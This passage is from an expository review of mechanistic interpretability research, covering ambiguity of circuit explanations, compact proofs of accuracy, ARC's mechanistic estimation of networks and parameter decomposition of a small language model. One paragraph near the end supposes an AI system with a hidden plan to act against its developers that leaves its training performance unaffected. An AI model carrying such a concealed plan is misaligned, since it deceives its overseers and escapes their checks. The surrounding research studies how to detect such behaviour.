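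One unit can fit several explanations. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. If we count outputs above 0.5 as "yes", the unit computes "at least one input is 1", but if we count only outputs above 1.5, it computes "both inputs are 1". The unit's activity gives no reason to prefer either cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network's units and connections, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm, and all of them passed a complete set of interventions like the pasting test described in the first section. Interventions can therefore refute an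 explanation, but passing all of them does not show that it is the only correct one.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

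The explanations disagree somewhat less than these counts suggest, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. XOR is also an extreme case. It has only four possible inputs, and its table of answers takes four bits, so there is little to distinguish one method from another. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to explain why it would.

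The compression claim still holds, since it requires only a short program that reproduces the network. The algorithm claim also holds if it means only that some short algorithm fits the network's internal steps. But the results weaken the stronger claim that a researcher has found *the* algorithm. Two explanations that agree on every tested input might still lead to different predictions about unusual inputs or the effects of further training.

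Choosing the shortest explanation is of limited help, because a small difference in length is weak evidence. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit. Under Solomonoff's weighting, an explanation two bits longer than its only rival still gets a fifth of the total weight.

Another option, suggested by Méloux and colleagues, is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. They also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, which several explanations can do equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions.

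Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of language can remove some of the ambiguity. Their ten networks for finding the most frequent letter gave seven different pruned circuits but only one program, because a D-RASP program doesn't specify which head or layer performs a step. They also pruned each of 21 networks repeatedly, and for 10 of them every run that passed the threshold gave the same program. This is limited evidence that the program is unique, since all the runs used the same method and library, and a different method might just as consistently produce a different program.

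Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying what it is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, then check whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other network. The score is 1 if there is no difference on average, and 0 if the network's own variants are always closer.

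Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that they had programmed in RASP to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. They made 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same program scored high against each other. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 against each other, and sorting programs scored only 0.01 against those that looked for duplicates, although all of them gave nearly the same answers.

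They also compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. If the result is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But the two families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their internal activity differ even if they used the same algorithm.

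The problem that Méloux and colleagues raised still partly applies to this method. To make variants of a trained network, Sun and Toneva first need a circuit that shows which parts they can safely alter. If many circuits fit equally well, the score may depend on which one they start from.

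## Testing an explanation by proof or by estimate

Several explanations of the same network can pass every intervention test. A more demanding test is how much people can work out about the network from an explanation without running the network on every input. Some researchers use explanations to shorten proofs that a network is accurate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses them to estimate accuracy from the weights, and compares these estimates with those from random testing that uses the same amount of computation.

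### Shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly. Gross and colleagues studied one network in detail and found that it uses a simple method, which the others share. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a 60 gets about 40 times as much as a 57. It then copies the numbers it attends to, mostly the largest.

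To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers write a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. They prove that, for any network with this architecture, the number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, so it is a guaranteed minimum. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A good explanation should give a short proof and a guarantee close to the true accuracy.

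A brute-force proof needs no explanation. The program runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the sequence 10, 60, 25, 40, the combined effect of the 10 and the 25 lies between the effects of two 10s and two 25s. If the network is right on every sequence that has 60 as its largest number, ends in 40 and contains at most one other number, either 10 or 25, it must also be right on the original sequence. So the program only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

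A still shorter proof has to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. It can find the worst case for each part of the network separately and add these up, but the separate worst cases may never occur together. Suppose one part contributes +5 or −5, depending on one of the numbers, and another part always contributes the opposite. The total is always 0, but adding the two minimums gives −10. If the second part depends mostly on that same number, the program can first move the second part's average for each value of the number into the first part, where the two cancel. In one proof, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

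| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Separate worst cases, after moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases only | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The first reduction makes the proof four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers it by a further 25 points. Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off between length and guarantee across the 102 proof strategies they tried. They also found that short proofs based on a simplified attention pattern gave tighter guarantees for networks that followed the pattern more closely. This link was loose, accounting for only 41% of the variation even in the clearest case.

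A proof that is quick to check can still depend on a lot of detail from the network. Gross and colleagues measure this by counting the numbers a proof must take from the network because they aren't in the explanation. The brute-force proof needs about $2^{30}$, one score for each possible answer to each sequence. Even the proofs that draw most on an understanding of the network need roughly 4,000 to 8,000, and the network has only 8,320 weights. In Python, the task takes six characters, `max(s)`. These proofs support the claim about the network's algorithm, but by this count they hardly compress the network.

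### Small errors that add up

The short proofs lose so much because they have to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. In these networks, a 64-by-64 table determines how much attention each possible last number gives to every other number. The table is close to a single repeated pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest component, so replacing the table with this pattern would lose very little.

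However, the program has to multiply several matrices to produce the table, and a shorter proof would simplify each matrix first. Each simplification introduces a small error. In the real network these errors don't build up, but Gross and colleagues can't explain why, so their proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

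The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each unit adds up 100 inputs with random weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and each input is off by 0.01. The errors mostly cancel, so the sum is typically off by about 0.01. If every error shifted the sum in the same direction, it would be off by 0.1. After four such layers the typical error is still about 0.01, but a proof that assumes the largest possible error at every unit has to allow for an error of 100.

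Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why random errors don't build up. If they are right, a network could run a short algorithm with a little harmless noise and still have no short proof of its accuracy. Failing to find such a proof would then be only weak evidence against the claim that the network runs a short algorithm.

Their study covers one toy task and networks without MLPs. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they say they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

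### Permutations and numerical integration

Proofs can also help settle disputes between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the disagreement over whether networks that combine permutations do so by multiplying matrices or by tracking cosets.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn both explanations into proofs for networks trained on permutations of five objects. Neither gave a useful guarantee on its own. They then found another symmetry, in which rearranging one of the inputs rearranges the output scores to match. If the symmetry were exact, one correct answer would imply that all 14,400 answers were correct. Trained networks have it only approximately, so the proof also has to bound the deviations. The proof took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

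This is good evidence that the fuller explanation describes those networks better than either earlier explanation does. It doesn't settle whether the fuller explanation is right for the other 55% of networks, because a weak guarantee could mean that a network works differently or just that the proof is too loose.

Modular addition raised a different difficulty, because researchers knew a formula for each hidden unit but still had to list hundreds of units to explain the MLP. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks using the Pizza method perform numerical integration.

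Suppose the two numbers sit at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the circle, so that their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle $(\alpha+\beta)/2$. Each unit has its own direction $\phi$. It measures how far the midpoint lies in that direction, replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by $\cos(\gamma-2\phi)$ to get its contribution to the score of the candidate at angle $\gamma$. If the units' directions are spread evenly round the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

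$$\int_0^{2\pi} \max\!\left(0,\ \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}-\phi\right)\right)\cos(\gamma-2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The total also depends on the midpoint's distance from the centre, which multiplies every score by the same factor. The right-hand side is proportional to the score in the rotation method. Each unit gives the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the integral. With 100 evenly spaced directions, the sum is within about 0.1% of the integral. A trained network's directions are less evenly spaced, so its error is larger.

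This replaces a long list of units with one formula and an approximation error. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such a sum, so a proof doesn't need a separate worst-case bound for every unit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four kinds of explanation and consider compact proofs promising because they meet many of the criteria for a good explanation. Jaburi has a stake in the method, having co-authored the permutation study and contributed to one of Gross and colleagues' proofs.

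### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest handling unstructured errors by considering what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. ARC, which funded their project, has taken this approach. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, treats explaining a trained network as giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss, deduced from its weights instead of from sampled runs. The same method works for accuracy.

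For example, take a logic circuit that outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. Each condition holds for a quarter of random inputs. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both conditions involve $x_2$, and an explanation that points this out corrects the estimate. A proof could never assume independence without establishing it. An estimate may assume it until someone finds a connection. (Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, set up an estimate of this kind for networks that find the largest number.)

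ARC judges estimates in two ways. The simpler one compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. The other, *surprise accounting*, counts bits of surprise. A check that the explanation depends on adds one bit if it had a one-in-two chance of coming out as it did, and 11 bits if the chance was one in 2,048. The total also includes any surprise left in the network's true accuracy once the estimate is known, much as a two-part code adds the bits for what its model leaves unexplained. ARC calls an understanding "full" if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of $2^{40}$ random networks would be 40 bits of optimisation.

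### A network with ten weights

*AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. One family consists of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. With only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, that means choosing the smaller. The smallest network that ARC works through has two hidden units and ten weights, and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, W_{\text{in}}x_0), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, W_{\text{hid}}h_1 + W_{\text{in}}x_1), \qquad \text{scores} = W_{\text{out}}h_2$$

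It chooses the position with the higher score. ARC first rescales the hidden units so that the input weights are +1 and −1, which doesn't change the function. For any fixed pattern of units being on or off, the second score minus the first is then

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

with $a_0$ and $a_1$ both positive. The network is right when $\Delta$ is positive for $x_0 > x_1$ and negative for $x_0 < x_1$.

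If we plot $x_0$ against $x_1$, the patterns divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, the network is right whenever the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the correct answer switches, so $a_0$ and $a_1$ have to be almost equal there. They match to within about one part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$).

ARC adds up the surprise as follows:

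- *14 bits* for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in $W_{\text{hid}}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- *4 bits* for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges.
- *22 bits* for the near-equality of the coefficients, at 11 bits for each of the two middle wedges.

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the estimate is nearly exact. The error rate follows from the geometry. In each middle wedge, the line where the network switches answers misses the line $x_0 = x_1$ by an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians. The network is wrong only in the two slivers between these lines, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs are drawn from bell curves centred on zero, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is

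$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate, and random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find it. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, since it probably took optimisation to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC's view is a judgement, because it did not measure how many bits of optimisation the training supplied.

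The analysis also led ARC to build a version of the network by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1. Its two scores are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$, which always give the right answer. For the inputs 3 and 5, its hidden units hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0, and the scores are 2 and −2, so it correctly chooses the first number.

The perfect version is not behaviour-equivalent to the trained network, because the two disagree on about one pair in 13,000, where the numbers are nearly equal, and give different scores on ordinary pairs too. The 40 bits are also too few to rebuild the trained network, whose ten weights take 320 bits at 32 bits each. Surprise accounting measures how well an explanation accounts for a network's accuracy, and explaining accuracy takes much less information than reproducing the network's function.

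### Larger networks and an open challenge

The next network in ARC's study has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every region separately would involve too many surprising results, so ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to check fewer of them. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as random sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. It again built a more accurate version by hand, which reached 99.99%.

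The approach has not yet worked on a network with 432 weights and 16 hidden units, which takes ten input numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that one hidden unit approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the most recent one, or zero if they are all negative. Other units compare the latest number with the largest of a set that leaves out one earlier number. These features are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to construct a network with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

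But the features don't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. They cover five of its hidden units, and most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate out in the same way. ARC couldn't match most of the trained units with units in its own version. It also left out the approximation errors, which grow as one approximate unit feeds into another. ARC had a plausible algorithm for the task, and the network contained recognisable pieces of it, but this was not enough for an adequate estimate.

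ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does. Running 1,000 random sequences takes about three million multiplications and typically gives the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. The mechanistic method has to match that precision with the same amount of computation, on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that it can't succeed through one lucky guess.

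Commenters on *AlgZoo* have made some progress. One predicted the activity of four hidden units from the two largest numbers seen so far and the time since the largest appeared, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Another found that the network reaches 100% accuracy if every input except the two largest is set to zero. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers, an effect that a description of the main mechanism would leave out. Neither commenter used these findings to estimate the network's accuracy, and ARC has not announced a solution in its later posts, so the challenge appears to be still open.

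### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is hard to beat because its accuracy doesn't depend on understanding the network. After $N$ runs, its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$, however complicated the network is. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well, given the right explanation.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the *matching sampling principle*. For every architecture $M$, there should be an estimator $G$ that works for every setting of the weights $\theta$, given a suitable explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most a constant multiple of that of $\theta$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator may use about as much computation as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and it must satisfy

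$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and the estimator has to give the average output over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. ARC added the context so that the explanation can't just contain the answer, since there are too many possible contexts to list an answer for each.

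One of ARC's examples shows why the principle might be true. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, but a simple analysis predicts 50%. Random sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the output depends only on the first ten bits, an explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact percentage.

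The principle is a much weaker claim than the hypothesis that a generalising network computes a simple algorithm. It allows the explanation to be as long as the network and incomprehensible to people. ARC expects most networks to contain structure too complex for anyone to understand fully, and wants an algorithm to use the explanation instead. The principle could be true even if the compression and readability claims were both false.

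ARC sees a possible role for compression. If a network can be compressed efficiently, the compressed version could serve as the explanation, and if it can't, perhaps an estimator designed for random networks will work on it. ARC has since said that this doesn't quite work as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse. The useful structure could then be in the scrambled result, and compressing the original weights would miss it.

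### Wide random networks

The clearest success so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of ReLU networks with random weights when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution.

A formula gives the average output of a first-layer unit. A weighted sum of such inputs also follows a bell curve, and if its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the unit's average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.399. The average over a thousand random runs would typically be within 0.02 of this. Units in the next layer add up many of these outputs, so in a wide network their inputs are again close to a bell curve. The method calculates the means, variances and covariances in each layer from those in the layer before. It also tracks some *cumulants*, which extend covariance to three or more units, to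 correct for the remaining differences from a bell curve.

For a network with a fixed number of layers of width $n$, random sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best new algorithm needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ for comparable accuracy, so it is faster once the network is wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's best algorithms outperformed sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations.

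ARC's algorithm did even better on rare events. If an event's probability is a hundredth of $1/N$, sampling with $N$ runs will usually miss it. With the same amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes estimated such probabilities with an error of less than 30%.

In actual running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because a small share of their operations takes most of the time. ARC also says its methods break down as networks get deeper, and has started a public contest to improve them. The second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and accepts entries until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

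The result also shows that a good estimate doesn't require a simple algorithm. Weights drawn at random almost certainly have no short description, and an untrained network doesn't compute anything useful. Yet its average output is easy to estimate, because its many unrelated contributions average out predictably. The estimate relies on the same lack of structure that makes a worst-case proof fail. Accurate estimates for random networks are therefore no evidence that trained networks contain short algorithms.

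### From random to trained networks

Training can make particular relationships among many units important, and the current method would ignore most of them. ARC hopes to record these relationships as they form by updating the explanation after each training step.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's personal views, describes several gaps in this plan. The most basic gap is that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. An estimator that finds an output of 1 on 100 of the $2^n$ inputs may count those 100, but it needs a structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs. Until someone makes this rule precise, nobody can prove or refute the matching sampling principle as a mathematical statement.

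He also writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case that requires finding and using a network's structure. He says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The 432-weight network is small enough to make this a serious concern.

Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, efficient analysis of the finished network would reveal no more than running it would. ARC therefore wants to study the training process instead.

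The ARC researcher suggests that a good explanation might be a series of programs. The series would start with a short program that takes a long time to run, such as the training program with its random seed, and continue with longer programs that run faster. This would again connect explanation with compression, but he presents the idea as a guess.

Another objection is about what an explanation should cover. ARC ultimately aims to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, including behaviour too rare to appear in tests. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a system's hidden plan to act against its developers might have no effect on its performance in training. An explanation of limited length would have to include that plan while leaving out many other details that don't affect performance either. Someone who had returned to ARC commented that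 it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

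## Splitting a language model into short parts

Nobody has yet fully explained ARC's network of 432 weights, and language models have millions or billions. The shortest known codes for language models still take around one bit per weight, partly because the models store memorised facts. But answering a question about one person's birthday doesn't require the stored birthdays of other people. A model's computation on each input may therefore have a short description even if the model as a whole does not.

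To find such descriptions, researchers split a model into many parts and list the few that each input uses. The length of the description depends on whether the reader already has the *dictionary*, the full list of parts, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A reader who has it needs only the index of each part in use. With 10,000 parts, each index takes about 13.3 bits, so an input that uses 200 parts takes about 2,700 bits. A reader without it needs the contents of those 200 parts. If each part consists of 2,000 numbers of 32 bits, that takes almost 13 million bits.

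Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the length of the dictionary because it is sent only once, so its length becomes negligible when spread over enough inputs. But that length matters most for the compression claim, because a description that can replace the network has to include the whole dictionary, however few parts each input uses.

### Dictionaries of activations

The most common methods split a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A single number in the list often doesn't correspond to any recognisable concept. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

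A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to separate these directions. It turns a list of, say, 768 numbers into a much longer list that is almost all zeros, then rebuilds the original by adding up one stored direction for each entry that isn't zero. A *transcoder* works the same way, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP's calculation.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes scoring autoencoders by description length. Suppose an autoencoder has 32,000 directions and uses 16 of them for one token. Identifying each direction takes 15 bits and giving its strength takes perhaps 8, for a total of 368 bits. The 768 activations they describe would take about 24,600 bits at 32 bits each. But storing the 32,000 directions for a single layer takes about 25 million numbers.

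Counting only the entries in use would favour ever larger dictionaries. An autoencoder with a separate direction for each of 500 million training tokens could describe each token with one entry, or 29 bits, but it would be a lookup table. A similar problem, called *feature splitting*, occurs on a smaller scale. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged a transcoder's dictionary from about 4,000 entries to 32,000, 57% of the directions in the small dictionary closely matched more than one direction in the large one. The larger dictionary had mostly divided up old entries instead of finding new ones.

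These dictionaries also lose a lot of information. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier study that replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million directions. The altered model did no better than GPT-4 would have done with 10% of its training compute.

Errors also build up across layers. In a language model with four layers, replacing one MLP with a transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats per token, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Training the transcoders together, on one another's imperfect outputs, reduced the increase to as little as 0.32. But when those transcoders received the original model's exact activations, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. Because more accurate inputs made the transcoders worse, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what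 each MLP does.

Attention is even harder to split into short parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built from transcoders don't fully explain why attention heads attend to the positions they do. Circuits built from autoencoder directions have needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

### Dictionaries of weights

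Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights instead. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Here $U_c$ and $V_c$ are lists of numbers. Part $c$ measures how strongly the incoming activations point along $V_c$, then adds that multiple of $U_c$ to the output. Each part is called a rank-one matrix. A 768 by 3,072 matrix contains 2.4 million weights, while one part takes only 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate calculations in superposition.

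The parts have to meet four requirements:

- *Parameter faithfulness.* The parts add up to the network's own weights. A remainder term takes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- *Minimality.* Each token needs as few parts as possible.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness.* Removing any combination of the parts that a token doesn't need, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- *Simplicity.* Each part does as little as possible. Limiting parts to rank one helps, but two unrelated calculations can still share a part if one uses positive values and the other negative values. An extra penalty on parts that many tokens need encourages training to separate them.

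A second network uses the activations to assign each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each token. Training then multiplies each part by a number between $g$ and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The network's predictions should stay close to the original's whatever happens to the unimportant parts. Bushnaq and colleagues choose some of the multipliers at random and others adversarially, adjusting them step by step to change the predictions as much as possible.

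VPD had two predecessors. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made every part as large as the whole network, so 10,000 parts of a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. It also required researchers to guess in advance how many parts each input uses. The second, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), introduced rank-one parts and random removal, and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied that method to GPT-2 small, but only on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. It found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport in one sentence and hardly affected the other. Two sentences place very few constraints on a model with over 100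 million weights, and Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can write new calculations into the unused parts.

### The lookup-table problem

An easier but weaker test would require only that the network still works when every unneeded part is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a lookup table could pass it. The table has an invented part for each training input, which gives the right output on that input and is marked as needed only there. One more part, never marked as needed, contains the difference between the network's weights and the sum of the other parts. This decomposition reproduces every training output using one part per input, but it reveals nothing about how the network works.

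For example, a network with a single weight of 3 multiplies its input by 3. A false decomposition could split that weight into three parts that add up to 3: a 3 needed only for the input 1, a 3 needed only for the input 2, and a −3 that is never needed. On the input 1, removing both unneeded parts leaves the first 3, so the answer is correct. But removing only the −3 leaves a total of 6, which doubles the answer. Requiring the answer to stay correct under every combination of these removals exposes the false parts.

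The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of parts is enough for one input and another set for a second, the two sets together should work for both. In principle, researchers could then combine explanations of single sentences into an account of the whole model.

But the test can be too strict. In a network with superposition, calculations that an input doesn't use still add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove only the parts whose noise is negative, and the remaining noise would add up to a large total. The same difficulty weakened Gross and colleagues' short proofs. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary apply the same removals to a whole batch of texts, so it has to find a systematic flaw. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness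 is enough.

### What 205 parts per token can do

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and split the 28 million weights outside its vocabulary tables into parts. They found 9,972 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. The last column below gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

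| Parts kept | Loss (nats per token) | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed parts, the model is about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. That percentage makes the decline look dramatic because progress late in training is slow, so even a 0.01-nat rise in loss lowers the percentage by 18 points. Encoding text takes about a third of a bit more per token than with the original model.

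The description of each token is short, since the 205 parts contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights that Bushnaq and colleagues split. The full dictionary of 9,972 parts takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, because each part takes either 1,536 or 3,840, depending on its matrix. The network that predicts which parts each token needs has about 540 million weights. It is a research tool, and a much smaller one might do the same job, but a complete account of when the model uses each part would have to include some such predictor. The results support the idea that each input uses a small part of the model, but they don't show that the whole model has a short description.

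The adversary also defeats the decomposition if it is given enough steps of adjustment. It can make the predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token equal probability would diverge by at most 10.8. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts have a very large effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be much more robust, although they don't expect or want complete robustness.

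When each method used its usual training objective, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, in all three ways that Bushnaq and colleagues counted them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, and transcoders usually train on activations. Transcoders that also trained on the final output beat VPD under the conditions they had trained for, in one case raising the loss only about half as much. VPD was more stable, and its loss varied by only about 0.1 nats across conditions in which the transcoders failed badly. Feature splitting was also rare in VPD, which used almost the same number of parts when given eight times as much room for them.

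But repeated runs don't find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part's directions with the closest ones from another run and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical. The average was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts and 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the problem that Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks also affects this method, and a part found in one run isn't necessarily *the* mechanism.

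### From parts to an explanation

Many of the parts are easy to recognise. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and several to the first character of an emoticon. Attention parts usually spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time would show only a piece of each part.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw *attribution graphs* to see how parts work together. The arrows in a graph show how strongly each part influenced later ones on a particular prompt. One prompt opens an angle bracket, and the model has to close it. The researchers pruned the graph for this prompt heavily, leaving 14 parts. Removing two of these from the original network cut the probability of the correct bracket from 55% to 5%, but they say the actual computation is far more intricate than the pruned graph.

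Researchers cannot run an attribution graph in place of the network, because an arrow gives the strength of an influence on one prompt, but not the rule for calculating one part's effect on another. They can run the D-RASP programs from small transformers on new inputs and count the errors, so those programs are stronger evidence in this respect.

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a short computation. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the sum of several parts' contributions, so the effect of two parts together isn't the sum of their separate effects. Even a few parts could therefore interact in complicated ways. Their first look at these interactions suggests that they may be simpler than the worst case, but they call this evidence far from definitive. They also know of no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

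They did edit the model using one part, which responds to emoticons. Changing its output direction made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, which supports their interpretation of the part. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with less disruption elsewhere, and they acknowledge that they chose an unusually easy case.

### Training a network to have small circuits

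Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train a network that is less tangled from the start, so that they don't have to untangle an ordinary one. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest transformers, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

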